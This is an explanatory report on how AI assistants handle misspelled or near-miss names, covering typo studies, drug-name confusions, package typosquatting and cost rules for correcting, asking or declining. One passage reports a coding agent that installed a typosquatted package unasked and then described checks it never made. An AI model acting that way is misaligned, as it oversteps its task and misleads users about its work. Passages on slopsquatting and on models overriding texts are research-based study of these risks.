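A single typo can do more damage in Japanese, because people often type it in Roman letters that software then converts. Typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation), for example, produces a meaningless string. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested 11 models and found that swapped and wrong letters consistently reduced accuracy. Both studies used fairly small models and put typos throughout the question, so a current assistant probably loses less accuracy from one misspelled name.

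An odd-looking name may be correct. In *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026) checked medication names from nursing-home records. Among 1,665 rare entries, 48% were misspelled drug names, 37% were correctly spelled drug names, and most of the rest were other correct terms or unclear. A program that treated every rare entry as a typo would have been wrong about half the time.

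### When a famous name hides an obscure one

Entity linkers often choose a famous entity over an obscure one. *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (2021) calls this entity overshadowing when the two share a name. In an example from *Focusing on Context is NICE* (2022), two linkers matched "Rome" to the city, although the passage was about the television series. In an experiment, people identified overshadowed entities as well as they did famous ones, so the context must generally have contained enough information to identify them.

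Average accuracy can hide such errors, so *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) tests systems on both the most popular holder of a name, such as the US president Abe Lincoln, and less popular ones, such as a musician of the same name.

In those tests the names were identical. When an obscure name differs from a famous one by a letter, language models can use that letter to tell them apart, but they don't always do so. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) uses about 12,000 real personal names that are one letter away from a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. For example, the surname "Adomite" is one letter away from the mineral "adamite". The researchers put each name into five short passages and asked 12 models to find the personal information. The table shows how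 often some of the models recognised the name as a person's.

| Model | Common US first names | All look-alike names | Names like a mineral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 86% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 81% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 72% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.2% | 59% | 3% |

The models' written reasoning showed that they often mistook the person for the similar-sounding thing. But the passages were deliberately ambiguous. One mentions "traces of Adomite" at a work site, and Adomite does sound like a mineral. In a survey, 204 people recognised only 66% of a set of look-alike names, and 33% of the mineral-like ones. Pham and colleagues chose survey names that models often got wrong, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the models' scores.

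Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 78% to 95% when the prompt included a warning about unusual names and an example much like the test passages. A real user is unlikely to provide such a strong hint.

### People whose names look like mistakes

Cathal Wogan, of the British campaign I Am Not A Typo, says that phones try to change his first name to "Cathedral" or "Catholic", according to The Star's *'I Am Not A Typo'* (2024). The campaign checked 13,532 names, each given to at least three babies in England and Wales in 2021, against Microsoft Word's British English dictionary. Word flagged 5,492 of them, or 41%, Cambrian News reports. The figure was 42% for names given to babies born in Northern Ireland in 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* (2024). TechSpot says the problem is especially common with Irish, Indian and Welsh names.

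These percentages count each name once, however many children have it, so the share of children affected is probably smaller. But Word also flagged some popular names. It marked Esmae as a typo, though parents gave that name to 2,328 girls between 2017 and 2021, and it accepted Nigel, which only 36 babies received in the same period. The comparison is a little unfair because there are many older Nigels, but it shows how a word list can lag behind the names people use.

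A red underline leaves a name in place, but autocorrect can change it. In a survey by I Am Not A Typo (2025), a combined 41% of UK adults reported one or the other. Microsoft has since added hundreds of names to its dictionary and improved its rules for detecting likely names. A language model's developers can't fix the problem by adding names to a list of accepted ones, because the model has no such list.

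### Drug names a few letters apart

In medicine, the nearest match can be a real but dangerous answer. Penicillin is an antibiotic, while penicillamine treats conditions such as Wilson's disease. In November 2025, a national safety alert warned that British healthcare staff were recording penicillin allergies as penicillamine allergies. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?* explains that if an allergy page lists individual drugs instead of drug groups, typing "penicill" brings up only penicillamine. A hurried nurse might accept it, and a doctor who later checks the record could then prescribe penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it.

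In this case, the software suggests a name and a person accepts it, so human approval doesn't always prevent the mistake. The Pharmaceutical Journal also reports that a three-week-old baby died in 2024 after a doctor chose sodium acid phosphate instead of sodium chloride from a drop-down menu.

Short searches make such errors more likely. Popular Science's *At US hospitals, a drug mix-up is just a few keystrokes away* describes at least seven incidents in which hospital staff typed three or fewer letters into a medication cabinet and then gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug. The letters "amb" match both Ambien, a sleeping pill, and ambrisentan, which widens blood vessels. Experts cited in The Hospitalist advise typing at least five letters and writing the reason for the prescription, such as "for sleep". ISMP, a medication-safety institute, also recommends capitalizing the parts of similar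 names that differ, as in vinCRIStine and vinBLAStine.

Changing an unfamiliar drug name is risky too. Lu and colleagues tested five programs that flag misspellings. All five were wrong about the same 100 names, 99 of which were correct names they had flagged, including the brand name Veozah. CharBERTDrug, one of the best programs, was right about only 46% of the brand names it flagged when those names were missing from its training data. If it had replaced those names instead of flagging them, it would have altered more correct names than misspelled ones.

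### Package names and invented software

Programmers install packages of ready-made code by typing their names. Most Python packages are on a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages are on npm. Anyone with an email address can register a name on either, and neither reviews first-time uploads. This allows typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a name one or two letters away from a popular package and waits for someone to mistype it. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) cites "tdqm", which imitates the popular package "tqdm" and appears in more than 960 files that list a project's required packages.

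Leaving a mistyped package name unchanged can do harm, and changing "tdqm" to "tqdm" would usually help. But the right name can depend on where it appears. Python programmers install "scikit-learn" but import it as "sklearn". Changing "sklearn" to "scikit-learn" everywhere would fix the installation command but break the program.

Models also invent package names when the user hasn't made a typo. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names in the answers didn't exist. All five models had 104 invented names in common, and 54 of those were one letter away from the name of a registered package. Some of these near matches may be chance, since the two registries hold about five million names.

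Even Churilov had trouble telling right names from wrong ones. Earlier versions of the study counted 26 names as invented by all five models, but the names came from correct code. The packages were listed in the registry under different names, as with "sklearn".

An attacker who registers an invented name can reach anyone whose assistant suggests it, a tactic known as slopsquatting. Of the 2,282 names invented by the models in Churilov's study, 25 were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Some of the other registered names may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved them to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

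Looking up a name on PyPI shows whether a package with that name exists, but not whether it's the one the user wants. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examined 179 package names that a detection program had marked as invented by coding models. About half existed on PyPI, including "pil", which resembles the name of the popular image package Pillow. The program had flagged the existing packages because their registry details looked suspicious, though at least one, "taskgraph", belongs to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

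### Correcting a text that should keep its errors

Sometimes the user wants to know what a text says, even if it's wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, tested whether models "correct" such texts against the user's wishes. They took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced entities with wrong ones in two ways:

- **Noise:** They turned an entity into a list of numbers using the language model BERT, added random noise, and chose the word in BERT's vocabulary that was closest to the result. This might change "Einstein" to "Bohr".
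- **Substitution:** They asked a model such as GPT-4o for a different entity of the same type with a name of similar length, such as "Isaac Newton" for "Albert Einstein".

Eight models then summarised the texts, rephrased them and answered questions about them. Li and colleagues counted a harmful correction when the output contained the original entity but not the replacement. The table gives the results for summaries. The middle column is calculated from their figures and excludes cases where a summary mentioned neither the original entity nor its replacement.

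| Model | Noise: restored, of all altered entities | Noise: restored, of those mentioned | Substitution: restored, of all altered entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.65% | 41% | 3.54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.88% | 33% | 2.53% |
| GPT-4o | 5.35% | 32% | 2.11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.78% | 20% | 1.86% |
| o1 | 3.88% | 25% | 1.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.84% | 13% | 1.51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81% | 19% | 1.51% |
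| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.88% | 6% | 1.52% |

The rates in the first column look low mainly because summaries leave out most details. When GPT-4o mentioned an entity altered with noise, it restored the original about a third of the time. The models corrected the substitutes less often, perhaps because the substitutes fitted the text better, whereas the noise method could replace a name of several words with a single word.

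Larger models generally restored more entities than smaller ones in the same family. GPT-4o did so nearly twice as often as GPT-4o-mini with the noise method, and Llama 8B more than twice as often as Llama 1B. Li and colleagues suggest that models with more knowledge are more likely to use it when it contradicts the text. An exception was o4-mini, which restored more entities than o1.

Telling models to preserve the meaning didn't always stop them from changing altered entities back to the originals. When rephrasing the noise-altered texts under that instruction, GPT-4o restored 10.47% of the altered entities, though o1 restored only 0.45%. In a multiple-choice test where models read an altered text and chose between its entity and the original, GPT-4.1 chose the entity in the text 64% of the time after a substitution but only 40% after noise.

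Entities central to the text were especially likely to change. GPT-4o restored 20.51% of them in its summaries of noise-altered texts. It restored 11.81% of altered entities in the first quarter of a text and 0.97% in the last quarter. Most of that gap is because summaries mention more from the beginning. When GPT-4o rephrased the whole text, the figures were much closer, at 17.98% and 13.67%.

Some of the measured corrections may also depend on how the researchers handled repeated names. When they excluded entities that occurred more than once, GPT-4o's correction rate for the first quarter of substituted texts fell from 4.39% to 1.67%, though the model still restored more entities there than later in the text.

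A single instruction to use only the given text, not the model's own knowledge, roughly halved the rate for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in summaries of noise-altered texts. GPT-4.1's rate fell from over 5% to below 2.5%. The instruction is easy to add, but users have to know that they need it.

Li and colleagues replaced entities with different ones rather than misspelling them. The original name is easier to recognize from a misspelling than from a substitute, so models might restore it more often, but the study didn't test this.

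### When the name is part of the content

When a user asks "Who made Aviatar?", the assistant uses the name to find the answer, but if the user asks it to copy, summarise or file a note about Aviatar, the name is part of what it has to deliver.

A quotation records what somebody wrote, including their mistakes. If a newspaper misspells a company's name and the company asks an assistant to quote the error in a complaint, correcting the spelling removes the evidence. Li and colleagues give a similar example for summaries: a student's essay places Confucius in the United States during the Civil War. If a teacher asks for a summary and the assistant changes the setting to ancient China, the teacher won't learn about the student's mistake.

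In data entry, other people and programs use the stored name later, often without the original document. Suppose the airline engineer asks an assistant to log an invoice for Aviatar and it enters "Avatar". A search for "Aviatar" will miss the invoice, and nobody reading the log will know why. The assistant could avoid this by keeping the typed name and putting any suggested correction in a separate field, and someone could still fix a real typo later.

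### Changes that users can't see or can't undo

Autocorrect is often just a nuisance because people can see the new word and retype it. A change is more likely to do harm when the user can't see it. Even researchers who look for silent substitutions can miss them, as Jung and Gonen found with made-up names.

Sometimes the affected person never sees the output. Pham and colleagues tested the prompts from Clio, an Anthropic tool that summarises conversations with Claude and is supposed to leave out personal names. In simulated conversations, a user asked for help paraphrasing a text that contained one of the look-alike names. The name appeared in 3.92% of the summaries on average. When the user also asked Claude to keep the name intact even if it looked like a typo, the figure rose to 18.20%, apparently because the summariser followed an instruction meant for the assistant.

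Telling the user about a changed name solves the problem only if they can still reverse the change. "Assuming you mean *Avatar*" is enough in a chat, where the user can object and ask again, but it's too late once a patient has received the wrong drug or a malicious package has run its code. Asking the assistant afterwards may not help either. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* describes a coding agent that installed "tdqm" without anyone telling it to. When later asked whether it had verified the package, the agent described in detail checks it had never made.

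## When should an assistant correct, ask or say it knows of no such thing?

If an assistant takes "Aviatar" to mean *Avatar*, it may spare the user a clarifying question or tell them about the wrong thing. To choose a reply, it has to consider how likely each mistake is and how much trouble that mistake would cause.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz applied this reasoning to LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft Outlook, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

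If the user wants an appointment, acting brings some benefit compared with doing nothing. If they don't, it does some harm. On average, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the user wants it is above:

harm / (harm + benefit)

If an unwanted appointment does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, LookOut should act only above 75%.

Asking is usually less annoying than creating an unwanted appointment, but it delays a wanted one. It therefore works best when the probability that the user wants the appointment falls between two thresholds. Below the lower one, doing nothing is better, and above the higher one, acting without asking is better.

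Horvitz notes that these thresholds depend on circumstances. An unwanted action disrupts someone more when they are concentrating on another task, so LookOut's threshold for acting should be higher then. Someone in a hurry loses more if the program does nothing, which lowers the threshold. When LookOut couldn't identify a date, it displayed the most relevant week of the calendar instead of picking a day.

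Designers of spoken dialogue systems, such as automated phone lines for booking flights, use similar thresholds. If the software's confidence in what it heard is fairly low, it uses an explicit confirmation: "You want to fly to Boston. Is that right?" If its confidence is higher, it uses an implicit confirmation, which builds the guess into the next question: "What day do you want to fly to Boston?" The caller can object but doesn't need a separate turn to say yes. *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* (Horvitz, 1999) lists related work with Paek that used models of users' goals to manage clarification in such systems.

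For a near-miss name, a clarifying question works like an explicit confirmation and a stated correction like an implicit one.

### Putting costs on the replies

Let *p* be the probability that the user meant the best match, and *n* the probability that they meant none of the things the assistant knows. The remainder, 1 − *p* − *n*, is the probability that they meant something else the assistant knows. A corrector or entity linker can estimate *p* and *n* by scoring "none of these" alongside its candidates.

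The costs below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter:

- A wrong silent correction costs 20, because the user may rely on it without noticing.
- A wrong stated correction costs 4, because the user can see the assumption and object.
- Stating a correction costs another 0.2 for the extra words, whether it is right or wrong.
- A clarifying question costs 1.5, because the user has to reply before getting an answer.
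- An unknown-name reply costs 3 if the user just mistyped a known name, because they get no answer and have to try again.

Everything else costs nothing. The expected costs are then:

| Reply | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Silent correction | 20 × (1 − *p*) |
| Stated correction | 0.2 + 4 × (1 − *p*) |
| Clarifying question | 1.5 |
| Unknown-name reply | 3 × (1 − *n*) |

The assistant should choose the reply with the lowest expected loss. Compared with a stated correction, a silent one reduces the loss by 0.2 but adds 16 if it's wrong. If *p* is the probability that the correction is right, a silent correction is better only when 16 × (1 − *p*) is less than 0.2. This means *p* must be above 0.9875, which is fewer than one mistake in 80 corrections.

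Stating a correction is better than asking a question when 4 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1.3, which means *p* is above 0.675. Saying that the name is unknown is better than asking when 3 × (1 − *n*) is less than 1.5, which means *n* is above 0.5.

Here are the costs for four versions of the Aviatar question, with the lowest in bold:

| What the assistant has to go on | *p* | *n* | Silent | Stated | Ask | Unknown name |
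|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message mentions blue-skinned aliens | 0.995 | 0.001 | **0.10** | 0.22 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| The user has been asking about science-fiction films | 0.85 | 0.05 | 3.00 | **0.80** | 1.50 | 2.85 |
| Only the name, with one film twice as likely as the other | 0.667 | 0 | 6.67 | 1.53 | **1.50** | 3.00 |
| The message mentions a maintenance hangar | 0.22 | 0.78 | 15.60 | 3.32 | 1.50 | **0.66** |

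In the third row, asking and stating a correction carry almost the same penalty, so the choice hardly matters. The better choice depends heavily on how much a question annoys people. If the penalty for a question is 0.5, a stated correction is better only when *p* is above 0.925, but if the penalty is 3, the threshold falls to 0.3.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. In the earlier example, the assistant had no record of Lufthansa Technik's platform and gave *Avatar* a probability of 99.6% for a bare question about "Aviatar". At that probability, a silent correction has an expected loss of 0.08 and a stated one 0.22, so the rule would choose the silent correction and give the engineer the wrong answer without a warning.

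Suppose an assistant makes a thousand corrections and estimates that each has a 99.6% chance of being right. If the estimates are accurate, the total loss is 80 for silent corrections and 216 for stated ones. If only 95% of the corrections are right, the totals are 1,000 and 400. The extra loss of 600 from correcting silently in the second case is much larger than the reduction of 136 in the first. An assistant shouldn't correct silently unless its developers have checked how often its near-certain corrections are right, including for obscure names.

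Looking up the name first is usually cheaper than asking, since a search takes none of the user's effort.

### Answering without choosing

The assistant can also give a mixed reply, saying that it doesn't know the name but also answering about *Avatar*. Suppose the penalty for this reply is 0.5 when the user meant *Avatar*, because the opening remark is a distraction, and zero when no known thing fits. If *Avatar* is the only candidate, the expected penalty is 0.5 × *p*.

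That can never exceed 0.5, so it is always lower than the 1.5 for asking "Do you mean *Avatar*?" A stated correction does better only when *p* is above about 0.93. With a single candidate and a short answer, an assistant has little reason to ask. But the arithmetic doesn't count the irritation of an absurd suggestion, so an assistant shouldn't bring up a film when someone asks about hangar software.

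When a name almost matches two real ones, the assistant can answer for both. If a user asks who directed "Aviatar", reading "James Cameron made *Avatar*, and Martin Scorsese directed *The Aviator*" takes less effort than answering a question. Asking makes more sense when each answer would be long. If the user wants a two-page essay on "Aviatar", an essay on each film would waste more of their time than asking which one they meant.

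### Drug names and sent messages

The thresholds rise when a wrong answer could do more damage. Suppose someone asks for the maximum dose of "hydralyzine". That spelling is one letter away from hydralazine, which treats high blood pressure, and two letters away from hydroxyzine, an antihistamine.

If both kinds of wrong correction are 50 times as bad as before, a silent one has a loss of 1,000 and a stated one 200. A silent correction beats a stated one only when *p* is above 0.99975, and a stated correction beats a question only above 0.9935. At *p* = 0.9, which was easily high enough to state a correction for a film, a stated correction for the drug has an expected loss of 20.2, so the assistant should ask. The threshold for an unknown-name reply stays at *n* = 0.5 because it doesn't depend on the loss from a wrong correction.

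"Do you mean hydralazine?" is still risky, because a hurried person may say yes to the wrong drug, as can happen with hospital menus. If 5% of people who meant another drug accept the suggestion, and each mistake counts as a loss of 200, the question's expected loss is 1.5 + 10 × (1 − *p*). Asking the user to copy the name from the label takes more effort, perhaps a loss of 2, but doesn't suggest an answer. On those figures, asking for the name on the label is better unless *p* is above 0.95.

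If a user says "Send the contract to Jon Smythe" and the assistant sends it to Joan Smythe, telling the user about the change afterward is too late to prevent the mistake. Suppose sending it to the wrong person does 100 units of harm, whether or not the assistant mentions the correction.

| Task | Wrong silent correction | Wrong stated correction | Cheapest reply as *p* rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film question | 20 | 4 | Ask, then state above 0.675, then stay silent above 0.9875 |
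| Drug dose | 1,000 | 200 | Ask, then state above 0.9935, then stay silent above 0.99975 |
| Sending a message | 100 | 100 | Ask, then send without a note above 0.985 |

Stating the correction never gives the lowest expected loss for the message, because the note adds 0.2 and prevents nothing. It becomes the best choice at some probabilities if telling the user immediately reduces the damage by more than about 13%, for instance because they can ask Joan to delete the contract. A better solution is to show the user the recipient's name before sending, or to delay the message briefly so that they can cancel it. Installing a software package calls for the same care.

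### How search engines handle doubtful spellings

Google follows a similar order, suggesting a correction when it is fairly sure and making it when it is very sure. Unlike the cost rule, its policy is to show a notice of the correction however sure it is. A one-line notice above a page of results is a small interruption, and if the rule gives it a cost of only 0.02, correcting silently is worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.99875.

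Undisclosed changes to search queries had annoyed some expert users for years. In 2007 Danny Sullivan, a search-engine journalist, noticed that a Google search for "oper labs" seemed to return results for "opera labs". In Search Engine Land's *Disclosing When Queries Are Autocorrected*, he accepted that such changes could be useful but wanted Google to disclose them. In 2002 he had objected to Google automatically changing spellings when a search found nothing, a practice it eventually dropped.

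Sullivan suspected that the new change came from Google's stemming, which looks for variants of a word, rather than from spelling correction. The number of results suggested that Google was searching for both "oper" and "opera". Without a notice, even a specialist had to infer what the software had done. Sullivan praised Yahoo for telling users when it had searched for more than they typed and explaining how to get an exact match. Such a notice had helped one user, William Atchison, work out why he had disappeared from Yahoo's results.

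But a notice only helps if people read it. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Enhanced "Did You Mean" Now Default* (2009), Google said users ignored its "Did you mean" suggestion even though it was in red. Google responded by putting two results for the suggested spelling at the top of the page, above the results for the original spelling. Someone who typed "matt cuttz" could then find pages about Matt Cutts without clicking the suggestion, and most of the page still showed results for "matt cuttz" in case they meant that.

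If half of users overlook a stated correction, a wrong one carries an average penalty of 12 in the film example, rather than 4. Asking is then better than stating a correction unless *p* is above about 0.89. Stating a correction also has less advantage over making it silently, but is still better up to *p* = 0.975.

### Three simpler policies

A developer might prefer a policy that needs no probabilities, such as correcting names freely because people find questions annoying. That annoyance is a good reason to avoid unnecessary questions, but the assistant should still state its corrections, which don't require a reply and add only a few words. With the penalties used for the film question, leaving a correction unstated can never save more than 0.2.

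Always disclosing a correction is much easier to defend. It protects people with unusual names and users of obscure products, even when the assistant is wrongly certain that a name is a typo. But adding "assuming you mean Shakespeare" after every "Shakespaere" would be tedious, and users might stop reading the notes. The assistant can usually include the intended name in a normal sentence instead. If a user asks when "Shakespaere" was born, the reply "Shakespeare was born in 1564" identifies the person without a separate note, whereas "1564" alone would not.

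The third policy is to ask whenever two readings lead to different answers. This avoids pointless questions. If someone asks whether "Aviatar" won an Oscar, the assistant can say yes, because both *Avatar* and *The Aviator* did. But the policy also requires a question when one reading has a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05. For a film, a stated correction then has an expected loss of 0.4, well below the 1.5 for asking. The policy works better for long tasks and irreversible actions, where a wrong guess does more harm.

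A question that offers only the two films leaves out the engineer's platform, so it helps to add "or something else?" or to ask where the user came across the name.

In ordinary conversation, the best simple policy is for the assistant to name the thing its answer is about, and to ask only when it can't cover the likely meanings in a short answer. Drug doses and irreversible actions need a stricter rule.

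### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. They should first try to resolve doubts from the context or by searching. If a question would be trivial, it may be better to state an assumption that the user can correct.

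In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, and the model should answer about Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different one. In another, a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", and the model should ask which team they mean or cover the possibilities, unless it already knows that the user supports the San Francisco Giants. The cost rule can explain the difference if one Rochester is much more likely to be meant than the others and no team clearly is. Both names are correct as typed, but the same reasoning applies to a misspelling that could refer to several things.

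OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst. The ranking matches the order of the invented costs for a film question:

| OpenAI's ranking | Reply to a near-miss name | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | Right silent correction | 0 |
| Hedged right answer | Right stated correction | 0.2 |
| No answer | Question, or unknown-name reply to a typo | 1.5 or 3 |
| Hedged wrong answer | Wrong stated correction | 4.2 |
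| Confident wrong answer | Wrong silent correction | 20 |

A ranking alone can't determine when to guess, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it.

OpenAI is more cautious about actions where a mistake could be serious. If a message suggests that the user mistyped or misremembered something, the model should lean towards asking for confirmation before taking such an action. One of OpenAI's examples of a serious mistake is sending an ex a text meant for the user's spouse. But OpenAI warns that too many confirmations of trivial actions can train people to approve everything automatically. Unnecessary questions about film titles could therefore make users less likely to think about a necessary one about a contract.

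OpenAI gives an example close to the drug case, in which a user uploads a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The assistant should say it can't read the label and ask for the medicine's name. OpenAI lists both guessing ibuprofen and replying only "I can't answer that" as violations.

Sometimes an assistant has no chance to ask a question. In another example, a developer asks for JavaScript code and nothing else, without saying where it will run. The model writes the code and states the environment it assumed in a comment at the top. An assistant that corrects a name in code could note the correction the same way, as long as a wrong guess would do no damage before someone reads the comment.

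Anthropic gives Claude a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before each conversation. In the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 (*System Prompts*), Anthropic tells the model to make a reasonable attempt when minor details are missing. The model should use available tools to resolve an ambiguity before asking the user. It should ask first only if it can't answer without more information, such as when the user refers to a missing attachment. In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic tells that model to address an ambiguous question before seeking clarification and to ask no more than one question per reply.

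These instructions favour stating corrections and giving short answers that cover several meanings. They might also lead Claude to try to answer the question about the Giants, whereas OpenAI wants its models to ask for clarification. The Opus 5 prompt is stricter about over-the-counter medicines for children. If Claude can't find the product's label, it shouldn't give a dose from memory.

Under the Opus 5 prompt, Claude should also keep caveats brief and generally avoid repeating parts of the user's message, because repetition can seem rude. When it states a correction, it can follow both instructions by naming *Avatar* without quoting the misspelling. But when an assistant doesn't recognise a name, it needs to repeat it so the user can see which name it means.

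The Opus 4.7 prompt tells Claude to explain that it often can't know whether an event happened after its knowledge cutoff. The same reply suits a product that may have launched last month.

The published prompts aren't complete. When Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a feature that its published prompt didn't mention, Claude described further instructions for particular tools, including web search (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). Anthropic may therefore have relevant guidance that it hasn't published. Models' behaviour also may not match published guidance, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

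### Wording that people notice

An assistant can choose the right reply but fail to make it clear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements from academic subjects. Some prompts asked whether a statement was true. In others, a supposed student or professor asked for search terms, study resources or papers about it. The researchers labelled phrases in the replies as explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise or confirmation.

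The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to the students and professors. But 29.4% of all those replies mixed pushback with affirmation, and the affirmation tended to come first. The replies averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback.

To find out whether readers noticed, the researchers recruited 300 English, German and Chinese speakers. Each person rated the accuracy of false statements on a five-point scale, read a model's reply to each one, and rated the statements again. The replies contained one of the following:

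- explicit refutation
- indirect pushback
- affirmation followed by indirect pushback
- affirmation only.

Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved the ratings in the right direction. Even then, only 46.7% of English speakers' final ratings and 43.8% of German speakers' marked the statement as inaccurate. After indirect pushback, both figures were below 29%. Chinese speakers' ratings changed significantly only after replies that affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly.

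These were long replies about difficult academic subjects, so people might notice a short remark about a film title more easily. Still, the results are a good reason for an assistant to begin by saying it doesn't know the name. "I don't know of a film called Aviatar" is much clearer than "Details about Aviatar are limited, but it sounds like an intriguing film," which suggests that the film exists.

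An assistant that states a correction should also do so before or within the answer, not after several paragraphs about *Avatar*. It need only say "Assuming you mean *Avatar*", without calling the user's spelling a mistake, which would be especially irritating if the spelling was right.

Here are suitable replies for the main cases:

| Situation | Suggested reply |
|---|---|
| The question mentions blue-skinned aliens | "James Cameron made *Avatar*." |
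| Earlier messages make *Avatar* likely | "Assuming you mean *Avatar*, the 2009 film, James Cameron made it." |
| The user gives only the name, and both films are plausible | "I don't know of anything called Aviatar. James Cameron made *Avatar*, and Martin Scorsese directed *The Aviator*." |
| The user wants a long essay, and both films are plausible | "Should the essay be about *Avatar*, *The Aviator* or something else?" |
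| The engineer mentions hangar software, and a search finds it | "Lufthansa Technik makes AVIATAR." |
| The engineer mentions hangar software, but the assistant can't search | "I don't know of any maintenance software called Aviatar, but it may be too new or specialised for me to know about. Your contract or login page may name the supplier." |
| The user saw the joke poster, and a search finds no such film | "I couldn't find a film called Aviatar. It may be obscure, or the poster may be a joke. Does it name a studio?" |
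| The user asks for a dose of "hydralyzine" | "I don't recognise hydralyzine, and several drugs have similar names. Could you copy the full name from the label?" |
| The user wants to send a contract to Jon Smythe | "Your contacts include Joan Smythe and John Smyth, but no Jon Smythe. Who should get the contract?" |
| The user wants a summary of a note about Aviatar | A summary that keeps "Aviatar", followed by: "I kept the name as written. If it should be *Avatar*, I can change it." |

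The reply about the joke poster asks for the studio because the assistant could then check the studio's own list of films.

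## How could a model be trained to choose the right response?

A developer can't write out the right reply to every near-miss name, so a model has to learn the choice from examples or rewards. Researchers have trained models to decline questions, explain what is missing and ask for clarification, but none of the studies below tested its method on near-miss names. Almost all used general questions, such as trivia, maths problems and vague requests. The trained systems that have been tested on misspelled names are spelling correctors, which can only change a string or leave it alone.

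### Building the training data

To score a reply, the developer has to know what the user meant. The simplest way to guarantee that is to start with a known name and misspell it. Changing letters at random would work poorly because it produces strings like "Avqtzr". A model trained on these could learn that typos look like noise and that anything pronounceable, such as "Aviatar", is a real name.

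Training examples are better when they copy the mistakes people make. *KeySense* (2026), which describes a system for ten-finger typing on touchscreens, used records of where people's fingertips landed around each key to model slips onto neighbouring keys and accidental touches by resting fingers. It then generated 146,331 pairs of faulty and correct strings from 7,700 words. A chat assistant would need similar measurements for phones and ordinary keyboards, as well as misspellings based on sound, which a keyboard model can't produce.

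A model that saw only misspelled names would learn to correct everything. The data therefore also needs rare real names and invented names that are just as close to famous ones:

| Training message | Target reply | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| "Who made Aviatar, with the blue aliens?" | Answer about *Avatar* | Treating every unfamiliar name as unknown |
| "Who makes Aviatar, our hangar software?" | Unknown-name reply, or "Lufthansa Technik" if a search result is supplied | Changing every name to its famous neighbour |
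| "Who made Aviatar, the film on this joke poster?" | Unknown-name reply | Assuming that every name has a match |
| "Who made Aviatar?" | Short answer covering both films | Learning one fixed meaning for each string |
| "Who made Avatar?" | "James Cameron" | Asking about every name |

In the hangar example, the developer knows the right answer but the model doesn't. Rewarding the model for answering "Lufthansa Technik" without a search result would reward a lucky guess.

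Training on invented names can also teach a model that odd-looking names are fake. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compared famous, obscure and invented Polish names, with some invented in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz", which resembles the footballer Robert Lewandowski. For athletes, the smaller models' tokenizer split famous names into 3.19 tokens on average and invented ones into 3.90. Token count alone separated the two groups with a score of 0.681, where 0.5 is chance. But the names of obscure real athletes averaged 3.98 tokens, so a model that treated longer names as fake would reject them too.

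Matching real and invented names by number of tokens isn't enough. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) did that but didn't control for letter patterns or how common the parts of each name were, so its detector may have responded partly to how natural a name looked. A developer could reduce this problem by changing one letter in many famous names, then searching for the results to sort them into real and apparently invented names. Both groups would then come from the same process. Jung and Gonen used a similar search to filter their made-up names. If a supposedly invented name turned out to be real, "I don't know of anything called that" would still be a truthful target response.

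Spelling alone can't settle every case, because an invented name one letter away from *Avatar* could also be a typo for it. The training data should therefore include the same string in different messages with different target replies. The proportion of invented names also matters. If they make up a third of the unfamiliar names in training, the model may treat unfamiliar names in conversation as invented at a similar rate, even though typos could be far more common there.

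### Teaching "I don't know" by example

The simplest training method is to show the model examples of good replies. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes one such method, R-Tuning, in which developers find questions the model gets wrong, replace the answers with "I don't know" and train the model on the result.

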